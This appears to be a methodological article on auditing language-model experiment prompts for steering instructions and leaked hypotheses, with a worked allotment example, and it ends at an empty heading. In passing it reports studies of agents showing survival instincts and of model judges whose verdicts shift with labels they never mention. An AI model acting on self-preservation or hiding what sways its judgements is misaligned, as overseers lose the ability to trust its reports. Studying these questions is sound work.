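# Checking prompts in language model experiments for steering and leaked hypotheses

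## What an experimental prompt contains and how it can give the answer away

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to other text, called the prompt. Auditing a prompt means checking it for anything that could produce the experiment's result by itself. In a typical experiment, the researcher writes two or more versions of a prompt that differ in one respect, collects many replies to each, and compares them. One version might mention that most residents of a town favour a building plan, while the other leaves this out. If the model favours the plan more often with the first version, the researcher concludes that it follows majorities.

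The conclusion is sound only if nothing else in the prompt produced the difference. If the prompt had also contained an order to agree with one's neighbours, the same replies might show only that the model obeys orders. Such a result is an artefact, meaning that it comes from how the researcher set up the experiment rather than from the thing under study.

### Two aims

Some researchers run these experiments to learn whether the model itself follows a crowd, holds stable moral preferences or deceives its users. Others use the model as a stand-in for people, because simulated participants are cheap and answer at once. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language model research in psychology, separates these aims because they require different evidence. Both require a reliable measure of the model's behaviour. For claims about people, the replies must also match human data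 and continue to match when the researcher changes the format of the prompt.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models as stand-ins for the participants in a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. They turned each human observation into a prompt, had several models answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistics on both sets of answers. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the size of the effects varied from model to model. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests a less demanding use, which is whether simulated participants can predict the direction of an effect well enough to help researchers choose which treatments to try on people. In group settings, the simulated and human effects pointed the same way in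 five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least as well about one time in nine.

A prompt that steers the model or leaks the hypothesis damages both kinds of study. In a study of the model itself, it makes obedience to the prompt look like a trait of the model. A study that uses the model as a stand-in for people has a further problem, because the human participants never read the sentence that gave the answer away. The model's answers may then match theirs without giving any reason to expect a match in the next experiment.

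### The parts of a prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a simulated resident's vote on a new car park depends on the neighbours' opinions. The prompt might contain the following invented lines.

| Part | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Sets the question or decision | "Decide how you will vote on the new car park." |
| Background facts | Describe the situation | "The car park would replace a playing field. Four of your five neighbours will vote for it." |
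| Persona setting | Gives the model a character, background or role | "You are Ruth, a retired nurse who has lived here for thirty years." |
| Format requirement | Fixes the form of the output | "Answer with one word, yes or no." |
| Procedural instruction | Supplies a step without which the experiment could not run | "Read your neighbours' messages before you vote." |

The researcher varies the sentence about the four neighbours. It may well push the model towards "yes", and the experiment is meant to find out whether it does, so an auditor cannot simply flag everything that influences the answer. The categories also overlap. A format requirement is often procedural as well, because the researcher's software may be unable to count answers that run to three paragraphs. If Ruth became "a retired nurse who hates to disagree with anyone", the persona setting would work almost like an order to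 agree.

### Three faults

An auditor looks for three things. The most direct is a steering instruction, a sentence that tells or encourages the model to show the behaviour the researcher set out to observe. In the car park study, it could read, "People usually go along with their neighbours, and you should do the same."

Some published prompts give the answer away. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulated societies built from language models, cites a study of how belief in fake news spreads in which the prompt told the simulated people to "demonstrate confirmation bias", the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) deliberately varied its prompts to test how much instruction a model needs before its choices align with those of real participants. The mildest prompt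 gave only a role, "You are a participant in a research study", which reveals that there is a study but not what it is about. The strongest told the model to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and named three of them.

Leading phrasing suggests one answer without ordering it, as in "Surely you won't be the only one on the street to vote no?" It is harder to spot than an order, partly because people write that way without noticing. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between suggesting and ordering. The prompt in its implicit condition reveals the user's opinion and then requests general information, while the prompt in its explicit condition instructs the model to support or challenge a position.

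The remaining fault is a disclosed hypothesis, which is text that lets the model infer what the researcher expects to find. An example is "This study measures whether residents change their vote to match the majority." A set-up that closely copies a famous experiment can also disclose the hypothesis, even when no single line of the prompt appears to reveal it.

This matters because developers train models to follow instructions. If a prompt tells a model to vote with its neighbours and it does, the result is equally consistent with a tendency to conform and with following the instruction. Repeating the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

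A steering instruction can distort the result even if it appears in both versions of the prompt, and it does most harm when it works only in combination with the thing the researcher varies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model votes "yes" in 50 per cent of runs when the prompt leaves out the neighbours and in 55 per cent when it mentions them. A leading question that adds 20 points to both figures leaves the difference of 5 points intact. But the instruction to go along with the neighbours has nothing to act on when the prompt leaves them out. It might keep the first figure at 50 and raise the second to 95, and the researcher would then report an effect of 45 points instead of 5.

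Faulty prompts can also hide effects. A leading question strong enough to produce "yes" in every run would hide any difference between the versions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials on seven classic psychological set-ups, reports that even a single persona sentence could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

### Clever Hans, Nim and demand characteristics

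Experimenters were giving answers away long before language models existed. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with cards showing numerals. Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8 per cent when nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89 per cent of the answers right when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

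Hans was responding to small, unintentional movements of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the story as a warning to researchers who study deception by AI systems. It describes the cue as an exhalation, but Pfungst had checked breathing and found that it made no difference.

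The blinder tests show how an incomplete attempt to hide cues can mislead an investigator. In more than a third of the trials with smaller blinders, Pfungst had been unsure whether Hans could see the questioner, and Hans answered correctly in 72 per cent of those doubtful trials. An investigator who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

The chimpanzee Nim is the closer parallel to research on language models, because the study of him was about language. Nim's teachers taught him 125 signs of American Sign Language and recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, found real regularities in the two-sign combinations that looked like the beginnings of grammar. Nim tended to put "more" first, for instance, and simple habits of position did not explain the overall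 pattern. The team then transcribed three and a half hours of videotape, which showed the teachers' signs as well as Nim's. Of the utterances in which Nim followed a teacher without a clear pause, 39 per cent only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. For children at a comparable stage, such imitations made up 18 per cent of utterances. Neither the teachers nor the many expert observers fluent in sign language had noticed how much Nim's signing depended on the teacher's. A list of Nim's signs alone could not have revealed this, and for the same reason an auditor needs the full prompt as well as the model's replies.

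A cue affects human participants by shaping what they think the experiment is about. In *The nature of hypnosis*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1959) called the cues that give away a study's purpose its demand characteristics. In an earlier experiment, researchers had hypnotised people, told them that they were poor and then that they were rich, and had them judge the size of coins. The participants judged the coins to be larger when told they were poor, apparently because feeling poor had changed their perception. Orne repeated the procedure with seven hypnotised students and eleven whom a colleague had secretly asked to fake hypnosis, without knowing which were which. The fakers, who had no reason to feel rich or poor, gave nearly the same results.

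Orne also asked the students what they thought the study was for, and two judges who had not seen the coin data read the transcripts. Both judges rated all twelve students who had shown the expected effect as having grasped the hypothesis. Of the five who showed no clear difference, at least one judge rated four as having missed it. The numbers are small, and students might have worked out the hypothesis afterwards from their own answers. The fakers are stronger evidence because that objection does not apply to them. A model instructed to show a bias is in the same position as the fakers, so data that fit the expected pattern do not prove that the model had the bias.

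Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, turned the idea into a general account. Demand characteristics are "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject", and they include campus rumour, the laboratory and the procedure. Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and try to be a "good subject". In informal trials with three or four people in each group, he gave people about 2,000 sheets of additions and left them alone to work. They continued for hours, and in one case the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. Orne also suspected that participants who see the hypothesis too plainly may act against it in order to be honest, and he thought experiments should settle when such cues change behaviour.

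He argued more firmly that no experiment is free of demand characteristics, so the researcher has to measure them. One of his methods was to explain the procedure to people who would never go through it, show them the materials, and ask what they thought the experimenter hoped to prove. Auditors now do much the same with language models in the recognition test, where they show a model the prompt and ask it to name what is being studied.

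### How a language model differs from a human participant

Orne attributed volunteers' compliance to their regard for science. Training a language model to follow instructions is enough to produce the same pattern. The larger difference is in prior exposure to the research. A student in 1959 might have picked up some popular notions about hypnosis but was unlikely to have read the coin study. A model's training text may include the original paper, textbook summaries and decades of commentary, all of which state the result. Lin gives the example of a standard personality questionnaire whose items appear word for word on the web, so a model's answers may reflect memorized text rather than any trait.

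*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that some classic effects appeared in models only when the prompt named the experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes the absence of such leakage a formal condition for studies that use models in place of people. To generalize a model's success from some scenarios to a wider set, a researcher has to assume that the scenarios in the wider set were not in the training data, which is hard to believe for a famous experiment.

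In other respects, a model is easier to check than a human participant. An auditor can read the whole prompt and has no physical cues to miss, although the prompt doesn't reveal the training data. Orne had to keep the people he questioned out of the experiment, but a researcher can ask a model about the hypothesis in one session and run the experiment in a fresh one that carries over nothing from the first. The researcher can also delete a single sentence from the prompt and rerun the experiment.

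### Four views of a sound prompt

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what makes a good prompt. One group wants neutral prompts, which describe the situation and the available actions and let the model decide what to do. Another would tell the model how the experiment is designed, because otherwise it will make its own assumptions, and these may change along with the variable the researcher is testing. Researchers who run stress tests or study mechanisms steer the model on purpose, and consider this legitimate as long as they only make claims about what the model does under that pressure. The last group doubts that anyone can judge a prompt by reading it, and would run the experiment with many wordings and report how much the results vary.

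## The case for neutral prompts, and the check for steering instructions

Researchers who want neutral prompts argue that an experiment must be able to come out either way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a tendency to follow crowds does so in 60 per cent of runs, and a model without the tendency does so in 20 per cent. Following the crowd is then three times as likely in a model with the tendency, so each run in which it happens is evidence for the tendency. If the researcher adds an order to follow the crowd, and both models obey in 95 per cent of runs, following the crowd is equally likely with or without the tendency, and the experiment measures obedience instead.

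Leaving the instruction out has little downside by comparison. A real tendency should still appear, perhaps more weakly. If nothing appears, the researcher learns something that the original prompt would have hidden.

Neutral prompts matter most when a study claims that a behaviour arose by itself. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a simulated landscape where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another, and reported that they showed survival instincts "without explicit instructions". If even one line of the prompt had told the agents to stay alive, the same behaviour would have been compliance. Many studies of simulated societies make similar claims of emergence, meaning that a pattern in the group arises from the members' interactions although nobody wrote it into the rules.

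An unremarkable sentence in a prompt can decide the outcome of an experiment. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compares two prompts for agents that face an impossible task. Both offer the same seven actions, which include refusing, stopping and passing the problem to a human. The main difference is that only one prompt tells the agent to stop if the tests it has to pass are logically flawed. Anthropic's model Fable normally passed the problem to a human and then stopped, but it shifted towards stopping straight away when the prompt included that instruction. A researcher who had seen only the runs with the instruction might have reported that Fable prefers to stop without consulting anyone. Other models responded differently to the wording, so researchers can't tell from the sentence alone how much it will distort the results.

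Some teams ban steering instructions from their prompts. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes experiments that change a model's choices by altering its internal activity. The prompts are the same with and without the alteration. They never mention the desired behaviour or the researchers' numerical targets, so the model can't reach a target simply by reading it.

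### How the PIMMUR review collected its prompts

The main evidence on how often published prompts break this rule comes from the September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles*. The name stands for six criteria for simulations in which several language model agents interact. Agents should have different backgrounds (Profile), respond to one another (Interaction) and keep track of earlier events (Memory). Their prompts should not prescribe the behaviour under study (Minimal-Control) or allow the model to work out what the experiment is about (Unawareness). Claims about human society should rest on comparison with human data or other real-world evidence (Realism). The check for steering instructions belongs to Minimal-Control.

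The team developed the criteria on a pilot set of 39 papers. Two members labelled the papers by hand and judged that 19 (48.7 per cent) satisfied Minimal-Control.

The team publicly registered its plan for the full review in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results. Searches of Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and arXiv returned 2,575 records. Language models, prompted with the team's criteria, screened the titles and abstracts and then the full texts. A paper had to use language models as agents in a group setting, examine some social or collective behaviour, state what it was simulating, and describe its method well enough to be assessed. The screening excluded benchmarks that only tested skills such as coding or mathematics, and left 350 papers.

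Many papers contain more than one simulation. The team counted two set-ups as separate studies if they investigated different phenomena in different settings, or if their environments or forms of interaction differed substantially. A change in the number of agents, the underlying model or the random seed did not create a new study. Three language models each listed the simulations in a paper, and a further prompt merged the lists, giving 576 studies in total. Of these, 196 dealt with the spread of opinions and information, including conformity and fake news. Another 131 dealt with group processes such as negotiation, 104 with social dilemmas, 96 with large-scale patterns such as markets and evacuations, and 49 with social cognition.

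The team then gathered each study's prompts and stated goal from the paper, appendices, supplementary files and code repositories. It needed the goal because a sentence that is harmless in one study can invalidate another.

### When an instruction counts as a violation

Under the review's coding rule, an instruction violates Minimal-Control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. In a rumour simulation, "interact with neighbors" passes as a procedural instruction, because agents cannot spread a rumour without contacting their neighbours. An instruction to "act skeptically" fails, because the agents could exchange rumours without it but the scepticism that the researcher reports might vanish.

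Under the rule, whether an instruction counts as a violation depends on what the study is trying to show. An instruction to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" would do no harm in a study of which agents choose to talk to each other. In a study of how messages change as they travel along a chain, however, it tells the agents to suppress the changes that the researcher is counting. The team found this exact instruction in a published simulation of the telephone game and marked it as a violation.

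The word "plausibly" leaves room for judgement, because a coder applying the rule has to guess what would happen if the sentence were removed. A removal test checks this by rerunning the experiment without the sentence. The team reran only five of the simulations, so nearly all of its verdicts about steering came from reading the prompts.

The rule would also prohibit the experimental treatment if applied too literally. For example, a report that most of an agent's neighbours support a plan is allowed only because it isn't an instruction. Persona settings that work almost like orders are harder to classify. The team wrote exceptions for such cases into the instructions for its auditor models.

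### What the auditor model does

The paper's appendix contains the full prompt for the auditor models. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The auditor takes the role of an expert in social psychology and experimental design. It receives the experimental prompt and a statement of the result that the experiment "aims to achieve".
2. It looks for explicit directions on how the model should behave. The examples cover telling the model to do something in a given situation, to exhibit a behaviour, or to avoid one. The analysis has to relate closely to the wanted result.
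3. It accepts persona settings such as openness, helpfulness and aggressiveness. It also accepts a "simple recording of some raw information of other people" and requirements about the format of the output.
4. It writes an analysis that identifies any phrases that are "suggestive, leading, or disclose the hypothesis". If the prompt is acceptable, it explains why.
5. It gives a verdict, where "Yes" means that the prompt is appropriate and neutral and "No" means that it contains problematic content.
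6. After a "No", it predicts the behavioural pattern, bias or artefact that the prompt is likely to produce, and rewrites the prompt without the steering instructions.
7. It repeats the verdict on its own at the end.

Having to predict the likely artefact is useful because it makes the auditor connect the suspect sentence to the study's result. If the auditor can't name an artefact, the sentence may be harmless. The analysis covers orders, leading phrasing and disclosed hypotheses, although the auditor's instructions don't define the last two.

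The auditor prompt also departs from the coding rule in other places. It omits the test of whether the experiment would run without the suspect sentence, and its list of exceptions includes no procedural instructions except format requirements. "If another agent makes you an offer, accept or reject it" tells the model what to do in a given situation, so it fits the pattern of a steering instruction, but a bargaining study could hardly run without it. The auditor has to infer from the stated goal that such a sentence isn't steering. The answer format could also cause errors. The task is to decide whether the prompt contains steering instructions, so the natural answer for a faulty prompt would be "yes", but the format uses "Yes" for a sound one.

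### The vote and the compliance rates

Six language models audited the prompts, and three adverse verdicts were enough for a violation. A tie therefore counted against the study.

The models found steering in 50.6 per cent of their individual judgments. After the vote, 53.3 per cent of the studies did not comply with Minimal-Control. These two figures suggest that the models mostly objected to the same prompts. If the judgments had been independent, each with a 50.6 per cent chance of finding steering, about 67 per cent of the studies would have received three or more findings of steering.

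The models may have objected to the same prompts because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether several votes make model judges more reliable. For one small model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because the errors were not independent. Six different models should do better than one small model voting repeatedly, but a vote among them can't correct an error that most of them make.

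Compliance varied widely by subject. It was 5.9 per cent for studies of persuasion and debate, and 68.4 per cent for studies of network formation, which examine who connects with whom. The review placed 18 simulations in the first group and 21 in the second, and the percentages correspond to 1 of 17 and 13 of 19. Both groups are small, but chance is still a poor explanation for so wide a gap.

The topics studied offer a better explanation. A simulation of persuasion usually needs an agent that is told to persuade. When the wanted result is a change of attitude, an auditor may see that instruction as steering. Whether it is depends on which agent receives it. Telling the persuader to argue for a donation is arguably procedural, while telling the listener to give way would determine the result. In a network study, by contrast, the prompt can just describe some people and ask the agent to choose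 among them. The 5.9 per cent may therefore exaggerate how badly persuasion researchers write their prompts.

In an earlier version of the audit, which covered 42 studies, five models flagged 65.3 per cent of the prompts. The new version uses a different set of papers and models, so its lower figure does not show that researchers have improved.

The review describes its compliance rates as upper bounds. The team could judge only the prompts it could find, and some repositories were empty while some papers printed only part of a prompt. The team recorded these cases as missing and excluded them, so each rate is the number of compliant studies divided by the total of compliant and non-compliant ones. Suppose 60 out of 100 studies release their prompts and 28 of those pass. The reported rate is 46.7 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the other 40 would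 have passed, to 68 per cent, if all of them would have.

The reported figure is an upper bound only if researchers who withhold their prompts comply no more often than those who publish them. The team considers this plausible, and it probably is, since careful researchers have more reason to show their prompts. The screening also pushes the figure up, because it excluded papers with too little detail.

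However, the label does not cover errors by the auditors. If they reject sound prompts, the true rate could be higher than reported. The team rates its confidence in the steering finding as moderate, partly because the models were generally stricter than human reviewers. It rates its confidence as high for each of the other five criteria.

### A worked audit

The following example applies the check to a complete prompt from an invented study. A researcher wants to show that overuse of a shared resource is contagious, meaning that people who see others taking too much start taking more themselves. The agents play members of an allotment association, and the prompt has eight sentences.

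| | Sentence | Label | Would the study run without it? | Could the effect disappear without it? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "You are Daniel, a competitive 52-year-old bus driver who rents an allotment." | Persona setting | Yes | Perhaps in part | Accept |
| 2 | "The twenty members share a water tank that holds 1,000 litres and refills overnight." | Background fact | Yes | Unlikely | Accept |
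| 3 | "This simulation looks at how overuse spreads from one member to the next." | Disclosed hypothesis | Yes | Plausibly | Remove |
| 4 | "Read yesterday's log before you decide how much water to take." | Task and procedural instruction | No | Not applicable | Accept |
| 5 | "The log shows that eleven members took more than the agreed 50 litres." | Raw information about others | Yes | Yes | Accept |
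| 6 | "When others take more than their share, you should do the same." | Steering instruction | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| 7 | "After all, who wants to be the only one sticking to the limit?" | Leading phrasing | Yes | Plausibly | Remove |
| 8 | "Reply with a number of litres and nothing else." | Format requirement | No | Not applicable | Accept |

In the comparison version, sentence 5 reports that every member kept to the limit.

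Sentences 5 and 6 have the same answers in the table but opposite verdicts, because sentence 6 determines how Daniel responds to the other members. Sentence 5 is the treatment, and it leaves him free to copy them, ignore them or take less to make up for them.

Sentence 1 passes because the auditor's instructions allow personality traits. A strict reader might still worry that "competitive" could make Daniel more likely to keep up with members who take too much. The researcher could drop the word without losing anything, but the audit's rules don't require it.

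Sentence 6 produces a predictable artefact because it has an effect only when combined with the treatment, like the order to go along with the neighbours in the car park study. Daniel takes more than 50 litres when the log shows overuse and probably about 50 when it doesn't, so the researcher reports that overuse is contagious. Sentences 3 and 7 bias the result in the same direction, but less strongly.

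The damage grows if twenty such agents share the tank for several days. Each agent that obeys sentence 6 adds to the overuse recorded in the next day's log, which the other agents read. The tank soon runs dry, and the researcher can report that the community destroyed its common resource, although the instruction alone could explain the collapse.

The corrected prompt keeps the five accepted sentences:

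> You are Daniel, a competitive 52-year-old bus driver who rents an allotment. The twenty members share a water tank that holds 1,000 litres and refills overnight. Read yesterday's log before you decide how much water to take. The log shows that eleven members took more than the agreed 50 litres. Reply with a number of litres and nothing else.

The hypothesis can fail with this prompt. Daniel may take 50 litres whatever the log shows, or he may take less because he expects the tank to run low. A model may still recognise the prompt as a textbook problem about shared resources, and the recognition test would have to establish whether it does.

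In this case deletion was enough. If an auditor model rewrites a prompt more freely, it may change the tone or add a fact, and the researcher would then be comparing prompts that differ in more than the steering. It is safer to delete the suspect sentences first and rewrite only where the remaining text no longer makes sense.

### Checking one's own prompts

Researchers can also run the check before an experiment. The PIMMUR team did this for its own simulations, using GPT-4o as the auditor. The team discarded any instructions that contained explicit behavioural directions or from which the auditor could infer the underlying theory.

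*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies the six criteria to a simulation of AI providers, regulators and the media. To meet Minimal-Control, its designers kept the words "gaming", "Goodhart" and "exploitability" out of every agent's prompt. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The provider prompts also don't describe what regulators might do, so a provider learns of an intervention only through its effects. Others can easily verify that a prompt avoids a list of banned words, but this is a weaker check than reading the whole prompt, because a designer could invite an agent to "find the easiest way to a high score" without using the word "gaming".

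Even a careful reader of a prompt can only predict an artefact, because models do not follow every instruction. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that guided people through exercises about their goals and obstacles. Its prompt never asked it to challenge participants in one study and directly asked it to in another, but it challenged them at the same rate in both. In an experiment meant to show that such agents challenge their users, an auditor would be right to flag the request under the coding rule, yet here the request seems to have made no difference. The two studies were not a strict removal test, but they show why a flagged sentence needs one.

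A neutral prompt can also give an unstable result, so Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers vary details of design and wording that should not affect the result.

### Does knowing the wanted result bias the auditor?

The auditor learns what result the researcher wanted and then searches for text that steers towards it. Knowing the hypothesis may lead the auditor to see steering that isn't there, because a sentence that looks like ordinary background to an uninformed reader can look suspicious to an informed one.

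Experiments with model judges make the worry reasonable. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration, in which an agent had to move 200 rows. One judge had also received a false warning from a supposed expert pre-screening. It failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99, even though both had confirmed that all 200 rows arrived. The comparison with the PIMMUR auditor is imperfect because the warning was false and pointed to a verdict, whereas the stated goal is true and leaves open whether the prompt is faulty.

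Asking for a corrected prompt could add to the pressure on the auditor to find fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which examines overcorrection by model reviewers, notes that leading instructions are especially concerning when a prompt asks for explanations and fixes. The PIMMUR auditor has to supply a fix only if its verdict is adverse, but it reads that requirement before starting its analysis.

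The auditor's written analysis would probably not reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels, such as a recent date or an expert author, to the answers that model judges were comparing. The labels shifted the verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned the labels. In one comparison, the "expert" label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 per cent, and none of its explanations acknowledged the label. An auditor swayed by the stated goal could write a sensible analysis and cite only phrases in the prompt.

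*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It gave a judge sample verdicts before the judge assessed new answers. When the samples leaned towards acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of human raters. An equal lean towards rejection had no comparable effect. If the PIMMUR auditors resemble this judge, a hint that something is wrong may influence them less than a hint that all is well. But sample verdicts are a different kind of cue from a stated goal, and the experiment did not test a stronger lean towards rejection.

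The review's figures count against an extreme version of the objection, though they fit a moderate bias as well as they fit no bias. The auditors knew the wanted result in every case and still cleared about half of the prompts. The two human annotators in the pilot cleared a similar share, 48.7 per cent, although they judged a different set of papers and had developed the criteria themselves.

Splitting the check between two models would work better than simply hiding the goal. The first model, without being given the goal, would list every sentence that tells the agent how to behave. The second would compare that list with the goal and decide which sentences could produce the reported result. This step needs the goal because the coding rule depends on it. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether "as accurately as possible" is a harmless request or the source of the result. The second model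 could still be biased, but it could no longer treat a background fact as an instruction.

*AgentHabit* (2026) uses a related form of blinding. Its experiments add one behavioural instruction to an agent's prompt, and a separate model labels what the agent then does. The labelling model does not receive the agent's prompt, and scoring stops if any substantive line of the instruction remains in its input. A prompt auditor has to see the prompt, so a blinded PIMMUR check would withhold the goal instead.

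Researchers could also measure the bias directly by giving the auditor a false goal. They might present the corrected allotment prompt once with the real hypothesis, that overuse is contagious, and once with the opposite claim, that people take less when others take too much. The prompt contains no instruction in either direction, so an unbiased auditor should clear it both times. Researchers could then use the share of such clean prompts that the auditor flags to estimate how much of the 50.6 per cent could come from false alarms.

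## The case for telling the model how the experiment is designed

The corrected allotment prompt no longer tells Daniel to copy the other members, but changing the log may still change more than their example. If the log shows that eleven members took too much water, the model may respond as if there is a heatwave, or as if the association never enforces its rules. If the log shows that everyone kept to the limit, the model may respond as if the week was wet and the committee is strict. Daniel might take more water in the first version because of the heat, and the researcher would attribute this to the other members' example.

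Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, blame this problem on blinding, the practice of withholding the design or hypothesis from the participant. Blinding is standard with people because it limits the demand characteristics that Orne described. Random assignment balances people's existing differences, such as their age, where they live and what they remember of last week's prices, between the conditions. But a simulated participant has only the details that the prompt states and the model fills in, and the model may fill in different details in each condition. Gui and Toubia therefore recommend unblinding, or telling the model how the experiment works.

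### The grocery experiment

Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products, from Coca-Cola to batteries, and tested each at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20 per cent. They first looked for hidden assumptions made by the model, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. One prompt gave the current price and left a blank for the price the customer had paid last time. Others left blanks for the price of a rival product and the number of days until the product expired. The numbers the model filled in rose with the current price in all three cases.

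These links make sense in real shops, where an expensive juice often sits next to other expensive juices. But they are a fault in an experiment on price, because the researcher wants to change only the juice's price. If the rival's price changes too, the comparison is confounded, meaning the researcher can't tell which change affected the purchases.

The blanks may exaggerate the problem. A model asked to fill in a past price will base its answer on the one price in the prompt, but it may assume nothing about past prices when asked only whether to buy. So the comparison with real purchase decisions matters more. Gui and Toubia collected 50 answers from the model for each product at each price, 22,000 in all. They also recruited 1,000 people, excluded nine, and asked the rest about all 40 products at random prices.

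People bought less as prices rose, but the model's average curve was an inverted U, with purchases becoming more likely at first and then less likely. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training data. It would be explained if the model's assumptions about the situation shifted with the price. If a very low price suggests that the juice is about to expire, or that every other juice is just as cheap, the customer has less reason to buy.

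A model playing a shopper doesn't always produce the inverted U. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model played a customer shopping for nappies, and the market share of Pampers mostly fell as its price rose. The prompt specified what the customer had come to buy, which may have left the model less to make up.

### Setting a price and finding a price

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to what they call an ambiguous prompting strategy. A prompting strategy is a rule that assigns a prompt to every question a researcher might ask. It is ambiguous if it assigns the same prompt to two questions with different correct answers.

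The prompt "The juice costs $12. Do you buy it?" can be read in two ways. The first is as a question about what a customer would do if someone set the price at $12 and changed nothing else. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(D)), where Y is a purchase and D is the price. The second is as a question about what customers do in places where juice happens to cost $12, written P(Y | D). Such places may be airports or expensive delicatessens, whose customers accept higher prices than shoppers in an ordinary supermarket would. An experiment is meant to answer the first question, but Gui and Toubia expect the model to answer the second because most training data are observational.

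They express the gap with a simple equation, Y = βD + U. Here β is the effect of the price itself, and U stands for everything else that affects the purchase. The slope in data from ordinary shops is then

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D),

where the second term measures how much U changes, on average, with each extra dollar of price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points. If dearer juice is also better juice, and the quality adds 6 points per dollar, the observed slope is only −4. If quality adds 12 points, the slope becomes +2, and a higher price appears to increase sales.

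Gui and Toubia also prove that no model, however advanced, can answer every question correctly under an ambiguous strategy. The same prompt can stand for two different questions, so an answer that is right for one must be wrong for the other. But the proof doesn't show that a model will get the experimenter's question wrong. A model that always treated a stated price as set by the experimenter would be right in every pricing experiment and wrong only about ordinary shops, which the experimenter isn't asking about. Finding out whether blinding misleads a particular model therefore requires a test.

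### Why more background facts helped only up to a point

Instead of disclosing the design, Gui and Toubia first tried stating the background facts, so that the model couldn't vary them. They generated 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and household size, and kept these the same at every price. The demand curve improved but still didn't match the human one.

Gui and Toubia next fixed the price of a rival product. For a pack of Coca-Cola with a regular price of $8.26, they told the simulated customers that a similar product also cost $8.26. The customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and refused it if it cost more, so demand fell in a single step. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, and some prefer Coca-Cola anyway. Gui and Toubia call the simulated customers' behavior focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever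 the question mentions.

They then used a panel of real people who had answered the same pricing questions and many questions about themselves. They gave the model these people's characteristics in twelve stages and calculated the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's purchase probability and the human's. With 14 demographic facts, the error was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut it to 0.097. As they added measures such as risk aversion, financial literacy and environmental attitudes, the error rose to 0.203, then ended at 0.193 with 30 facts.

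Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism explains the rise, but they added the facts in only one order. The most useful fact was the one closest to the decision, so the kind of fact may matter more than the number of facts. A researcher also needs human data to know when to stop adding facts, and there is none when simulating a new product.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin accepts both that models rebuild the whole scenario when the treatment changes and that stating more facts makes those facts too prominent. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, are more hopeful about stating background facts. They gave simulated survey respondents only an age and a sex. Before a question about illegal immigration, one version of each respondent read a statement in favour of border security, and the other read that immigrants contribute to the economy. They then asked about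 things that neither statement could change in a real person, such as race and citizenship, which they call negative control outcomes. Any difference in these outcomes between the two versions shows that the model has changed the person as well as the treatment.

The answers differed between the versions in most of the models tested, including Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The same thing happened when simulated users talked to an agent that praised or disparaged a book. Some of the difference is noise. With 30 trials per version, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits evenly. But noise can't easily explain why the estimated effect of the treatment also changed as the team added facts, and then settled.

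The choice of facts mattered here too. In several models, adding region, income, education and marital status to the survey made the mismatch worse. Adding religion usually reduced it, as did adding answers to questions close to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. Lin and colleagues did not test disclosure, so their results support Gui and Toubia's diagnosis but don't show which remedy works better.

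### What disclosure achieved

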